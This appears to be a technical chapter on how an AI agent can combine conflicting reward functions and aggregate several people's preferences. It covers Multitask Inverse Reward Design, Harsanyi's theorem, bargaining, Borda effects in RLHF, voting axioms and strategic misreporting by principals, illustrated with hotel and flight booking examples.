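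No distribution can fully satisfy both the first property and the strong version of the third. An agent that trusts whatever the inputs agree on will be wrong if they share a mistake. Considering every combination of weights instead would make it doubt behaviour that both inputs support.

### Multitask Inverse Reward Design

The researchers' own method, Multitask Inverse Reward Design (MIRD), combines the behaviours that the two rewards produce instead of their weights. It keeps IRD's assumption about how well a reward serves its purpose, but allows the two inputs to have different purposes. To draw one reward from the distribution, the agent takes these steps:

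1. Draw a number b between 0 and 1. In the tests, values near 0 and 1 were more likely than values near one half.
2. Simulate a set of trajectories. For each one, follow the first input with probability b and the second with probability 1 − b.
3. Treat the whole set as demonstrations by one person, and use inverse reinforcement learning to find a reward that would explain them.
4. Keep that reward as one sample, and start again with a new b.

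The form of inverse reinforcement learning in step 3 finds a reward whose noisily optimal behaviour has the same feature counts as the demonstrations. If v₁ and v₂ are the inputs and b is the share of trajectories that came from v₁, the sampled reward w therefore satisfies

μ(w) = b μ(v₁) + (1 − b) μ(v₂).

Krasheninnikov and colleagues prove in their first theorem that every reward in the distribution leads to behaviour whose feature counts are a mixture of those produced by the input rewards. If the input rewards all lead to the same count for a feature, so does every reward in the distribution, which gives the strong version of the third property.

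The second theorem shows that a mixture is never worth less than following the worse of the two inputs. True value is a weighted sum of feature counts, so the value of a mixture is the same mixture of the two inputs' values. If following one input is worth −9 to Alice and following the other is worth −8, a mixture with b = 0.25 is worth −8.25, and no mixture is worth less than −9.

The theorem offers no protection if both inputs are terrible. It also holds only in the environment where the agent simulated the trajectories, and only for an agent that follows one sampled reward. It doesn't cover an agent that plans with the average of the sampled rewards, which may lead the agent to choose behaviour that neither input would produce.

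### The independent-features variant

MIRD lacks the first two properties. With A and D as inputs, it simulates only the bookings that those two rewards produce, so it may leave out bookings that suit only B or C. A variant called MIRD-IF, for "independent features", adds the missing combinations by drawing the reward it follows in step 2 from all the combinations of individual weights, not only from the two inputs. The number of combinations doubles with each feature on which the inputs differ, so ten such features give 1,024.

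Krasheninnikov and colleagues compare both versions with five simpler methods that work directly on the weights. The table shows which properties each method has, according to their analysis.

| Method | Strongest version of agreement kept | All combinations of weights | Intermediate trade-offs | Balanced behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add the two inputs | Medium | No | No | No |
| Multiply Gaussian likelihoods | None | Yes | Yes | No |
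| Average the two inputs in random proportions | Medium | No | No | Roughly |
| Average all combinations in random proportions | Weak | Yes | Yes | Roughly |
| Pick one combination at random | Weak | Yes | No | Yes |
| MIRD | Strong | No | No | Yes |
| MIRD-IF | Weak | Yes | Yes | Yes |

They recommend MIRD when the agent must act on the distribution, and MIRD-IF when it matters more that the distribution includes the true reward.

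### The Cooking tests

Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested the seven methods in Cooking, a small grid world they built. The agent can turn flour into pasta or dough, and dough into cake or avocado toast, but it can't reverse any of these steps. The planner penalizes any action that reduces what the agent could still achieve under rewards drawn from the distribution. The researchers ran each test with five random seeds.

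In one set-up, the first input reward gave 3 points for cake and the second gave 3 for toast, while both gave 1 for pasta. If each input's highest score was wrong, the true reward might favour pasta, so a cautious agent should save the flour. All four methods that consider every combination of weights did this. MIRD made dough, because neither input would lead to pasta. Krasheninnikov and colleagues count saving the flour as a success in a test of robustness and as a failure in a test of whether the agent uses what the inputs agree on.

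When both inputs gave cake a positive weight (1 and about 0.1), the agent made cake under every method except multiplying Gaussian likelihoods. That method's posterior for the value of cake had a mean of 0.55 and a standard deviation of 0.71, which leaves a 22 per cent chance that the value is negative. The assumed noise was large compared with the weights, so the agent remained uncertain even though the inputs agreed.

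The last test gave toast a weight of 1 in one input and cake a weight between 0.01 and 0.7 in the other. The agent was supposed to make dough and then stop, because it couldn't know which dish to make. Adding the rewards always led to toast. MIRD and MIRD-IF were the least likely to favour toast just because its weight was larger, but with both methods the agent sometimes did nothing because the inferred reward for dough was negative. MIRD-IF was less balanced than MIRD, despite its "yes" in the table, because two of the four combinations of weights favour toast, one favours cake and one favours neither.

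These tests mostly confirm what the analysis predicts, but they used one toy environment and inputs that the researchers largely wrote by hand. The researchers didn't test whether the distributions help an agent choose questions. MIRD also needs a known environment with a manageable number of states, and every sample requires a full run of inverse reinforcement learning, which could take too much computation in a realistic task.

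### One traveller or two

A small example in the appendix shows most clearly how MIRD differs from adding rewards. Krasheninnikov and colleagues give only the numbers, but these could describe an agent choosing among three hotels based on closeness to the beach, closeness to a museum, and whether the price includes breakfast.

| Hotel | Features | Value under [1, 0, 0] | Value under [0, 1, 0] | Sum |
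|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beach | [1, 0, 1] | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Museum | [0, 1, 1] | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Midway | [0.9, 0.9, 0] | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.8 |

Adding the two rewards leads the agent to book the midway hotel. With a nearly optimal planner, MIRD produces only mixtures of the beach and museum hotels. Both hotels include breakfast, so every reward MIRD samples also leads the agent to a hotel with breakfast, although neither input reward gives breakfast any weight.

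Suppose the two rewards are conflicting accounts of what Alice wants. She may have left out breakfast because every hotel she looked at included it. If her real weights are [1, 0, 1], the beach hotel is worth 2 to her, the museum hotel 1 and the midway hotel 0.9. Adding the rewards then leads to the midway hotel, which is worse for her than following either reward alone. MIRD guarantees her a value of at least 1.

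That caution helps only if breakfast matters. If the two inputs are equally likely to be right and breakfast is worth c under both, an even mixture of the beach and museum hotels is worth 0.5 + c on average, so the midway hotel is better whenever c is below 0.4. An agent that is unsure which input is right, but sure that Alice doesn't care about breakfast, should therefore book the midway hotel too.

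The same numbers can also describe two people who must share a hotel, although the paper does not interpret them this way. Suppose [1, 0, 0] accurately describes Ben's preferences and [0, 1, 0] accurately describes Chloe's. The midway hotel gives each of them 0.9, while an even mixture of the other two gives each of them 0.5 on average. Every mixture of those two has a total value of 1, compared with 1.8 for the midway hotel. MIRD's bound guarantees Ben only what he would get if Chloe chose, which is nothing. MIRD is designed to be prudent about error, but here it discards the midway hotel, which is a good compromise.

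If both rewards describe Alice, their conflict is also a reason to doubt the zero on breakfast, but it isn't if one describes Ben and the other Chloe. Krasheninnikov and colleagues connect adding rewards with Harsanyi's theorem about combining several people's utilities, and point out that the theorem assumes those utilities are correctly specified. Shelton (2000) had already treated agents with several goals and agents with several users as one problem, and warned that merging the rewards into a single number can lose vital information. The hotel example suggests that the agent should also record whose objective each reward describes.

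### Deciding between error and disagreement

The agent can treat a conflict between sources as an error if the person whose objective is being inferred would correct one of them after seeing both. It can treat the conflict as a disagreement if the sources describe different people's objectives and each person stands by hers. Compromising with a mistake helps nobody, so when both problems occur, the agent should correct each person's reward before looking for a compromise.

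If the conflicting rewards come from different people, disagreement is a better first guess than error. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites a finding that annotators disagreed on more than 30 per cent of the examples in two preference datasets, and that fewer than a quarter of those disagreements were purely annotation error. Even so, developers of major public preference datasets have often used a single annotator or reduced several labels to one.

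The most direct evidence comes from showing people the conflict. *When Choices Are Mistakes* (Nielsen and Rehbeck, 2022) reports a laboratory experiment in which people said which rules of rational choice they wanted to follow, then made choices between lotteries where they could break those rules. Many people who broke a rule they had endorsed revised their choices to fit it. *VariErr NLI* (2024) applies a similar idea to disagreements about the meaning of sentences. Annotators explain their labels and later judge whether those explanations hold up, which helps separate mistakes from legitimate differences.

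People may revise an answer because they think the experimenter expects it, so a revision doesn't prove that the first answer was a mistake. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) describes both main versions of the lottery test as involving some "education" or "preaching". The agent should therefore show Ben the hotels his reward would book without suggesting that he change the reward. If he does change it, the agent should check whether the revised reward predicts his later choices.

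It should also ask whether the two sources come from the same circumstances, since Alice's views on night flights differed between working days and weekends. The available options matter too. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) partly attributes the gap between what young adults say they want from social media and what they click on to feeds optimised for engagement, which users have little power to change. Similarly, if Alice eats toast whenever the café has it, her history of eating cake reflects the café's stock more than her preferences.

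Sometimes one person endorses both of the conflicting sources. Alice may insist that she wants to eat toast and admit that she will keep choosing cake. Calling this an error assumes that either her stated preference or her behaviour is the right one. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022) finds that, for people with inconsistent preferences, behaviour is a good guide to welfare on some platforms and a poor one on others. It leaves open how best to combine behaviour with other information. The agent could at least ask Alice in advance which source to follow when they conflict.

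If the agent is still in doubt, it can compare how bad each of the two mistakes would be. Suppose it has two unsigned hotel rewards, and thinks it equally likely that they are two drafts for one traveller or accurate accounts of two people. It shows the resulting bookings to whoever wrote the rewards. If a draft is wrong, there is a 70 per cent chance that someone will correct it. If the people really disagree, there is a 10 per cent chance that someone will change a reward. When nobody changes anything, the probability of disagreement rises to 75 per cent. Booking the midway hotel gains each person 0.4 if they disagree, and loses 0.6 if there is one traveller who values breakfast at 1. The midway hotel is the better choice here because the probability of disagreement is above 60 per cent. Asking about breakfast might be even more useful, because if nobody cares about it, the midway hotel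 is the better choice in both cases.

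## Learning and aggregating several people's values

An agent that serves both Ben and Chloe is playing a multi-principal assistance game. Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, define this game formally. Each principal i has a private reward function Rᵢ. In the version they analyse, each principal gives one demonstration, and the agent then looks for the trajectory ξ that maximises

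W(R₁(ξ), R₂(ξ), …, Rₙ(ξ)).

W is a social welfare function, a rule that turns several people's utilities into one score, such as their sum or minimum. A single principal shares a goal with the agent, but when there are several, each wants the agent to favour their own goal and may be tempted to misreport it.

The designer of such an agent must decide whose data to collect, how to infer each person's utility, how to put the utilities on a common scale, and which welfare function to apply. A later step can't make up for a failure in an earlier one. For example, no welfare function will protect a traveller if the agent has no data about her.

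### Whose data to collect

Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, start with everyone a system will affect. If that group is too large to ask, developers can draw a representative sample, as organisers of citizens' assemblies do, or let people vote for representatives. But developers have often used paid platforms such as Mechanical Turk to recruit evaluators, who may not resemble the people affected.

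Conitzer and colleagues want feedback that people find natural to give, that reveals their values, and that a system can use. Demonstrations are natural, but they show only what a person likes best. In an example from Fickinger and colleagues, one person values three actions at 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and another values them at 0, 0.4 and 0.6. The middle action has the highest total, 0.8, but neither person would demonstrate it. The midway hotel has the same problem, so the agent needs to ask about second choices too.

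### Inferring two travellers' preferences

Suppose the agent doesn't know how much Ben and Chloe mind flying at night. For each of them, it considers penalties of $0 and $3 equally likely. Ben chose the $8 daytime flight over the $6 overnight flight, and Chloe chose the overnight flight. The agent updates its beliefs about each person separately, with β = 1.

| | Ben | Chloe |
|---|---|---|
| Flight chosen | Daytime | Overnight |
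| Probability of that choice if the penalty is $3 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| Probability of that choice if the penalty is $0 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| Probability that the penalty is $3 | 0.86 | 0.23 |
| Expected value of the overnight flight | −8.58 | −6.70 |
| Value of the daytime flight | −8 | −8 |

Chloe's choice is the weaker evidence. If she did mind night flights, the overnight flight would be only $1 worse for her, so she might well pick it by mistake.

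If the two can travel separately, the agent books each person the flight they chose. If they must share a flight, the average value is −7.64 for the overnight flight and −8 for the daytime flight, so an agent that maximises the average books the overnight flight. An agent that maximises the lower of the two expected utilities books the daytime flight, because the lower utility is −8.58 for the overnight flight and −8 for the daytime flight. The two rules would still lead to different bookings if the agent knew for certain that Ben's penalty was $3 and Chloe's $0, because the overnight and daytime flights would have averages of −7.5 and −8 and minimums of −9 and −8.

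The calculation assumes that both travellers mean the same thing by "overnight". People may disagree about what broader values such as fairness mean, as well as how important they are. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the value systems of agents with preference-based and inverse reinforcement learning*, therefore learn both a measure of how well an outcome serves each value and the weight each person gives each value. They tested this in simulations of firefighting and of route choice in a road network, where correlations between the values made the weights harder to learn.

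### Putting utilities on a common scale

Doubling all of Ben's utilities, or adding 10 to each, would not change which gambles he prefers, so we can't tell from his preferences alone whether a night flight hurts him more than it helps Chloe. The flight example avoids this problem by measuring everything in dollars, which assumes that a dollar matters equally to both of them. That assumption is unreasonable if Ben is much poorer than Chloe. If one of his dollars counts for more than about 2.24 of hers, the daytime flight has the better total.

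Another approach scores each person's best option 1 and worst option 0, but the result can then depend on an option that nobody wants. With only these two flights, Ben's and Chloe's preferences cancel out exactly, however strongly either of them feels. If the list also included a $30 daytime flight that neither would take, that flight would score 0 for both of them. The gap between the original two flights would then be about 0.03 for Ben and 0.06 for Chloe, so the overnight flight would win.

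### Harsanyi's theorem and the sum

The economist John Harsanyi gave the best-known argument for adding utilities. His aggregation theorem has these premises:

- Each person's preferences between gambles satisfy the four von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions.
- The agent's preferences on behalf of the group satisfy them too.
- If everyone is indifferent between two gambles, so is the agent.
- Everyone agrees on the probabilities.

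It follows that the agent's utility must be a weighted sum of the individual utilities, plus a constant:

U = a₁U₁ + a₂U₂ + … + aₙUₙ + constant.

By the third premise, two gambles that give everyone the same expected utilities must be equally good for the agent, so only those expected utilities matter. In a coin toss between two options, each person's expected utility is halfway between their utilities for the two options, and by the second premise the same is true of the agent's. This pattern holds for every other mixture, so the agent's utility is a linear function of people's expected utilities. If the agent must also follow any preference that everybody shares, it never needs negative weights.

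The theorem doesn't determine the weights. With equal weights, a gain counts the same whoever receives it, and the total over many trips is highest. But the sum doesn't depend on how gains and losses are distributed. If Ben and Chloe take the shared trip 50 times, the overnight flight costs Ben an expected $29 in total and gains Chloe $65. If she paid him $1 a trip, both would be better off, but the sum would be the same as if she paid him nothing.

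The economist Peter Diamond objected to the second premise. Suppose Ben and Chloe equally value the only window seat. If their values have equal weight, giving the seat to Ben scores the same as tossing a coin for it, though many people would call the toss fairer. An agent that prefers the toss violates the condition about mixing outcomes, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

### Learning the weights from questions

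In *MORAL* (Peschl, Zgonnikov and colleagues at TU Delft, 2022), people's answers determine the weights. The agent first uses inverse reinforcement learning to infer a separate reward function from each expert's demonstrations. It divides each reward by the size of the total that the expert's learned policy earns, so that a reward with large numbers doesn't dominate the others. This total still depends on the reward's arbitrary zero point. The agent then shows an expert two trajectories, asks which is better, and updates a probability distribution over the weights. It picks pairs for which either answer would rule out a large share of the remaining weights. Between questions, it trains using the distribution's average weights.

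In one test, an agent on a six-by-six grid could rescue six people or stand by a fire extinguisher, which earned it a hand-written reward. It learned a second reward from 50 demonstrations of rescues. A program answered questions comparing trajectories, preferring those that saved more people and, in a tie, those that spent longer at the extinguisher. After 10 questions the agent consistently saved everyone, and after 25 it also made good use of the remaining time.

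Whoever answers the questions sets the trade-off. If Ben answered for himself and Chloe, the agent would learn to avoid night flights. With Peschl and colleagues' method, someone must choose a respondent instead of choosing weights. That choice may be easier to make openly, but it is no less important.

### The minimum and bargaining

Maximising the minimum protects whoever would do worst. It suits cases where a loss could be severe and nobody can compensate the loser. However, it can impose large losses on many people to spare one person a small loss. If 100 travellers like Chloe shared the flight with Ben, this rule would still select the daytime flight, which would cost them an expected $130 to save Ben 58 cents.

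Maximizing the minimum, like worst-case planning for one person, depends on where the scales start. Suppose the agent credits Ben with a $3 travel allowance whichever flight he takes. His values become −5.58 and −5, Chloe is now worse off than Ben on the daytime flight, and maximizing the minimum now selects the overnight flight. Maximizing the sum would still select the same flight as before, because both totals rise by $3.

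Bargaining solutions start from what each person would get if they failed to agree. John Nash's 1950 version maximises the product of everyone's gains over that fallback. Doubling one person's utilities doubles the product for every option, and adding a constant to them shifts the fallback by the same amount, so neither affects the choice. In the table, the agent must pick one of the two flights and can't toss a coin between them.

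| Rule | Overnight | Daytime | Flight booked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | −7.64 | −8 | Overnight |
| Minimum of expected utilities | −8.58 | −8 | Daytime |
| Nash product, both fallbacks worth −10 | 4.69 | 4 | Overnight |
| Nash product, both fallbacks worth −9 | 0.97 | 1 | Daytime |

The choice of flight depends heavily on the fallback. If Ben could drive instead, which he values at −8.5, he would rather drive than take the overnight flight, and the agent would have to book the daytime flight however much Chloe lost. A person with good alternatives therefore gets more, at the expense of someone who badly needs an agreement. People do bargain this way, but it is a questionable standard for a system meant to serve them all.

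### Principals with different beliefs

Harsanyi's fourth premise fails when people disagree about facts. In *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, Desai, Critch and Russell illustrate this with two people, here called Ben and Chloe, who own a robot that will divide a cake. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. The cake will look either red or green to the robot's sensors. Ben is 90 per cent sure that it will look red, and Chloe is 90 per cent sure that it will look green.

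Splitting the cake gives each of them 20. If the robot instead gives Ben the whole cake when it looks red and Chloe the whole cake when it looks green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27 by their own beliefs, so both prefer this to an even split. A robot that adds their utilities with fixed, equal weights would always split the cake, because 20 + 20 is more than 30.

Desai and colleagues prove that a policy is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy is better for both principals, only if the weights change with the evidence. The weight on principal i must be proportional to

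initial weight × probability that i gave to what the agent has observed.

The agent then applies these weights to each person's expected utility, which it calculates from that person's own beliefs. If the weights start equal and the cake looks red, they become 0.9 for Ben and 0.1 for Chloe. Giving Ben the whole cake then scores 27 and splitting it scores 20, so the robot gives it all to Ben. If Ben and Chloe had had the same beliefs, the weights would have stayed fixed, as in Harsanyi's theorem.

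The arrangement works like a bet and has the same weakness. Ben and Chloe together expect 54, but no division of the cake is worth more than 40, so at least one of them is overconfident. Over a long period, the person who better predicts the agent's observations also gains increasing control over it, although being well informed doesn't make someone's interests more important. Before agreeing to such a policy, the owners could test the sensors together. If that settled the factual dispute, they would have no reason to bet.

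### Pooling demonstrations from like-minded people

Many systems treat everyone's data as if it came from one person. Noothigattu, Yan and Procaccia (2021), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning From Like-Minded Teachers*, identify a case where this works. They assume that all the teachers share one underlying reward, and that each teacher's reward weights differ from it only by independent random noise. The agent applies an algorithm such as maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning to all the demonstrations at once, and learns a policy whose feature counts match their average. Under the shared reward, this policy does about as well as picking a teacher at random and copying that teacher's policy.

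Copying a random teacher works well if the noise is small, but some loss remains however many teachers there are. The guarantee can also require a lot of data. With three features, a discount factor of 0.9 and 95 per cent confidence, about 80,000 teachers are sufficient for an error of 1, on a scale where total reward can't exceed about 17. Fewer may be enough in practice.

Noothigattu and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, no algorithm can do better than copying a random teacher. They construct a problem with three actions in which noise leads exactly a third of the teachers to prefer each action, although one action is best under the shared reward. A different shared reward, with a different best action, produces the same three-way split, so even unlimited demonstrations aren't enough to determine which reward the teachers share.

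Ben and Chloe do not fit the assumption, because their choices differ through a real difference in values rather than noise. If the agent pools their two choices as though one traveller had made both, the probability of the $3 penalty is 0.65. The overnight flight is then worth −7.96, so the agent still books it, but only narrowly. If Ben and Chloe each make their choice ten times, the pooled odds in favour of the $3 penalty rise to about 530 to 1, and the agent confidently books the daytime flight. An agent that keeps their records separate becomes nearly certain that the penalty is $3 for Ben and $0 for Chloe, and the average still favours the overnight flight.

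### Pooled comparisons and the Borda count

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a language model using a reward model learned from people's comparisons of answers. They usually pool comparisons from many people without including who made each one in the reward model's input. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls such missing information hidden context.

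A reward model trained on comparisons pooled from several people has been proved to rank options by their Borda count, which is the average probability that an option wins against the others. The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a reward model that can give each option any score. Under the Borda voting rule, voters rank the candidates, and each candidate earns points for every rival ranked below it. A developer who pools comparisons is therefore applying a voting rule, usually without having chosen it.

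A Borda count can differ greatly from the average utility. In an example by Siththaranjan and colleagues, a chatbot advises students on paying for college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American grant for low-income students. If 80 per cent of students lose 1 unit of utility from seeing the information and 20 per cent gain 10, showing it raises average utility by 1.2. But it loses four comparisons out of five, so the chatbot learns to leave it out.

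The rule can also miss a good compromise. Ben ranks the beach hotel first, the midway hotel second, and the museum hotel third, and Chloe ranks them in the opposite order. If both choose reliably, each hotel wins half its comparisons, so the Borda count is a three-way tie, even though the midway hotel has by far the highest total value.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can, in general, recover how options rank by average utility from anonymous comparisons of this kind, because a choice shows which option a person prefers but not by how much. Pooling does preserve that ranking if the hidden differences act like the same well-behaved random noise on every option.

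Their partial remedy is to learn a range of scores for each answer instead of a single score. They tested it on a dataset in which some raters had judged answers by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. The visible text explained 0.89 of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data, but 0.53 for the two combined. This drop indicates that the combined scores also depend on something outside the text. Scoring each answer near the bottom of its range also reduced how often the reward model scored a harmful answer above a safe one, from 25.1 per cent of prompts designed to elicit harm with the ordinary model to 13.4 per cent. Accuracy on helpfulness fell slightly, from 68.2 to 66.2 per cent. The hidden difference here was between two sets of instructions, so the test doesn't show how well the method finds disagreements between people.

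### How much average utility pooling can lose

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measure the loss by distortion, which is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility that a method achieves, in the worst case over all possible populations. A method with a distortion of 2 might achieve only half of the best achievable average utility. Utilities run from 0 to 1, and each person's choices between two answers follow the same noisy model as Alice's, with the same β.

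Noise in people's choices is useful here because it reveals how strongly they feel. Suppose 51 per cent of people value answer X at 0.1 and Y at 0, while the other 49 per cent value Y at 1 and X at 0. Y's average value is almost ten times X's, but if everyone chose perfectly, X would win 51 per cent of the comparisons. With noisy choices at β = 5, people who barely prefer X often pick Y by accident, while those who strongly prefer Y almost never pick X, so Y wins 68 per cent.

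They reveal it only imperfectly, because the probability of a choice is not proportional to the difference in utility. If each person makes a single comparison, the distortion of any method is at least

(β/2) × (1 + e^−β)/(1 − e^−β),

which is about 1.08 for β = 1 and 2.53 for β = 5. Nash learning from human feedback achieves this limit. It looks for a probability distribution over answers that no other distribution beats, on average, in pairwise comparisons. The distortion of RLHF is at least about β when β is large. It can grow exponentially with β, or even without limit, when the trained model must also stay close to the original one, as it usually must in practice.

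These worst cases show why it helps to record who made each comparison, though not how much utility a typical model loses. With enough comparisons from one person, an agent could work out all her relative utilities, including how strongly she holds each preference.

### Voting rules and axioms

Some researchers ask instead whether a method meets basic standards of fairness, called axioms. Conitzer and colleagues cite Arrow's impossibility theorem, which concerns rules that combine individual rankings of three or more options into a group ranking. Arrow proved that if a rule works for every set of rankings, follows unanimous preferences, and ranks any two options using only people's rankings of those two, it must always follow one particular person. Harsanyi avoids this result by using the strength of people's preferences as well as their order.

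With rankings alone, the choice of rule can decide the outcome. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters and three options.

| Number of voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 4 | A, B, C |
| 4 | A, C, B |
| 9 | B, C, A |
| 4 | C, A, B |
| 2 | C, B, A |

C wins under the Borda rule, with 25 points to B's 24 and A's 20. A wins under instant runoff, which eliminates C because it has the fewest first-place votes, leaving A to beat B by 12 votes to 11. Majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. The ranked-pairs rule breaks this cycle by dropping the narrowest majority, A over B, so B wins.

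Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, test reward learning against two axioms. Pareto optimality requires the learned reward to rank one option above another if everyone does. Pairwise majority consistency requires the learned reward to match the majority on every pair of options if the reward model can express a ranking that does so. They assume each person's ranking comes from a weighted sum of features and the learned reward has the same form. Under these assumptions, standard training, which penalises the reward for each comparison it gets wrong, can violate both axioms.

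*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) uses a single voter to explain how training can overrule a unanimous group. Her weights on two features are (0.5, 1), and the options are (1, 0), (0, 0) and (−0.01, 0.01), so she prefers the third option to the second by only 0.005. If the length of the learned weight vector can't exceed 1, training puts nearly all the weight on the first feature, because that best fits her much stronger preferences for the first option over the other two. The third option then scores below the second. With several people, disagreement has much the same effect as the limit on length, because large weights increase the training loss on the choices of whichever side they contradict.

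A Borda count never overrules a unanimous preference, so these failures don't contradict the result of Siththaranjan and colleagues. Their reward model could give each option any score, whereas a weighted sum of features may not be able to express the Borda ranking. Ge and colleagues construct another rule that satisfies both axioms with weighted sums. Hollender and Kraiczy keep the standard training and look for other remedies. More flexible reward functions can still fail, including polynomials of any fixed degree and small neural networks. In an idealised setting, the training respects unanimity if the comparisons cover all directions evenly and have equal length, though it can still go against a majority. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) studies what is lost by imposing the axioms.

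The researchers constructed all the examples of these failures, and nobody yet knows how common the failures are in real training data. Satisfying both axioms would not protect Ben either, because majority consistency would require the overnight flight if two travellers like Chloe outvoted him.

### Protecting minorities

*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) points out that if 50.1 per cent of people prefer one of two answers, both RLHF and Nash learning give that answer every time, even though 49.9 per cent prefer the other. The paper proposes that a model's answers should reflect the size of each group. *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) proves that a single reward can't align a language model with sufficiently diverse preferences, and its title refers to an alternative, maximising the minimum.

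Sometimes the agent doesn't have to give everyone the same thing. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) uses what a system knows about its users to vary its answers. Suppose half the users want one answer and half want another, and the right answer is worth 1 to a user and the wrong one 0. Any fixed mixture of the two answers has an average value of 0.5, while a system that can tell the groups apart achieves 1.

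The task is harder when groups overlap, because someone in several groups can still receive only one answer at a time. Brodkey and colleagues learn a single policy that does well for every group, measured against the best fixed mixture of answers for each group. The policy's guaranteed distortion approaches the limit that Gölz and colleagues found for a whole population. In a test using people's ratings of four coffees and simulated comparisons, the average distortion for the worst-served group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning.

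The developer has to name the groups in advance, so a minority that nobody thought to list gets no guarantee of its own. The method also needs more data as the smallest group shrinks, and it cannot satisfy both Ben and Chloe when they must share a flight.

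## Principals who misreport their preferences

An agent's only principal has little reason to mislead it. Suppose Ben is traveling alone and would pay only $3 to avoid a night flight. If he tells the agent he would pay $10, it may spend $7 of his money to avoid one. But when he shares a flight with Chloe, a false report can get him a booking that an honest one would not.

| | Overnight, $6 | Daytime, $8 |
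|---|---|---|
| Ben, true penalty of $3 | −9 | −8 |
| Chloe, no penalty | −6 | −8 |
| Average if both are honest | −7.5 | −8 |
| Ben, stated penalty of $10 | −16 | −8 |
| Average if Ben states $10 | −11 | −8 |

The false report switches the booking to the daytime flight, which leaves Ben $1 better off and Chloe $2 worse off. Any stated penalty above $4 would have had the same effect. Chloe can switch it back by claiming that a night flight is worth more than $6 extra to her, and Ben can then raise his figure again. If the agent caps the weight on night travel at $10 in either direction, both will report the maximum. Their reports then cancel, and the agent books the cheaper flight. It would do so even if Ben's true penalty were $9.

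Principals can manipulate the rule of maximising the minimum in the same way. With honest reports, it selects the daytime flight. But if Chloe falsely says that flying by day would cost her $2 in missed meetings, the daytime flight's lowest value falls to −10, below the overnight flight's −9, and the rule selects the overnight flight instead.

### What Gibbard's theorem rules out

In Fickinger and colleagues' game, the agent turns everyone's demonstrations into a trajectory of its own, possibly using chance. They apply a general theorem about such procedures that Allan Gibbard published in 1978. Gibbard calls a procedure straightforward if everyone has a strategy that is at least as good as any other, whatever the rest do, so nobody needs to guess what the others will demonstrate.

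The theorem states that every straightforward procedure is a lottery over procedures of two simple types:

- The agent can end up with only two possible trajectories.
- One person chooses from a fixed menu of lotteries over trajectories.

An agent can draw a name and book that traveller's favourite hotel, or pick two hotels at random and hold a majority vote, without giving anyone a reason to adapt to the others. If it instead uses everyone's demonstrations to choose among three or more hotels by highest total value, highest minimum value or Borda count, somebody will sometimes gain by adapting. This result assumes that a strategy that is best for someone stays best for some range of similar preferences.

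Under the Borda count, misreporting can leave everyone with the option they like least. Suppose three hotels get 2, 1 and 0 points for being ranked first, second and last. Ben ranks beach first, midway second and museum last, while Dev, a third traveller, ranks midway first, beach second and museum last. Honest rankings give beach and midway 3 points each and museum none. If Ben moves midway to the bottom of his list, beach wins by 3 points to 2. If Dev also moves beach to the bottom of his, all three hotels have 2 points, and a random tie-break could send both travellers to the museum hotel. *Distributional Preference Learning* showed that annotators can have an incentive to misreport when a developer pools their comparisons, and *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) concludes that annotators become strategic once they understand the aggregation rule.

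Economists usually get around the theorem by assuming limits on what people want or by charging them. If everyone has a favourite office temperature and likes other temperatures less the further they are from it, setting the thermostat to the median favourite is strategyproof. A payment scheme charges each person for the loss that their report causes others. Ben would owe $2 for switching the flight, more than the $1 he gains by lying, but someone with a true penalty of $10 would willingly pay it. Fickinger and colleagues use neither remedy, because rewards for real tasks can have several peaks and their agent doesn't handle money. Instead, they try to change the theorem's assumption that people care only about what the agent does afterwards.

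### Manipulating feature matching

A procedure might still be safe in practice if profitable lies were too hard to find. Fickinger and colleagues show that they are easy to find when the agent pools everyone's demonstrations and fits one reward by maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning. With n people and one demonstration ξᵢ from each, the agent chooses the weights w that maximise

Σᵢ w·φ(ξᵢ) − n log Z(w),

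where Z(w) is the sum of exp(w·φ(ξ)) over all trajectories. Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives

μ(w) = (1/n) Σᵢ φ(ξᵢ).

The agent's feature counts will therefore equal the average of the demonstrations. A strategic demonstrator who would like the agent to have feature counts μ* can work backwards from this. She needs to demonstrate

φ(ξᵢ) = nμ* − (the sum of the other people's feature totals).

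Often no trajectory has these totals, so she looks for behaviour whose totals have the smallest squared distance from them. Checking every trajectory would take too long, since their number grows exponentially with length. Instead, she can solve for the probability of each state and action at each step. Feature counts are weighted sums of these probabilities, and the only constraints are linear ones that make the probability of arriving in a state equal the probability of leaving it. This least-squares problem can be solved in polynomial time, meaning that the work grows only as a fixed power of the problem's size.

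Suppose Ben and Chloe each demonstrate ten bookings, and consider only the number of night flights. Ben takes a night flight when it saves more than $3, which happens on four of the trips. Chloe takes one whenever it is cheaper, which happens on six. If both are honest, the agent aims for the average, five. Ben can lower the average to four by demonstrating 2 × 4 − 6 = 2. If Chloe anticipates this, she demonstrates 2 × 6 − 2 = 10, and Ben's best reply is then to demonstrate none. The average is back at five, but their demonstrations no longer show what either would do alone.

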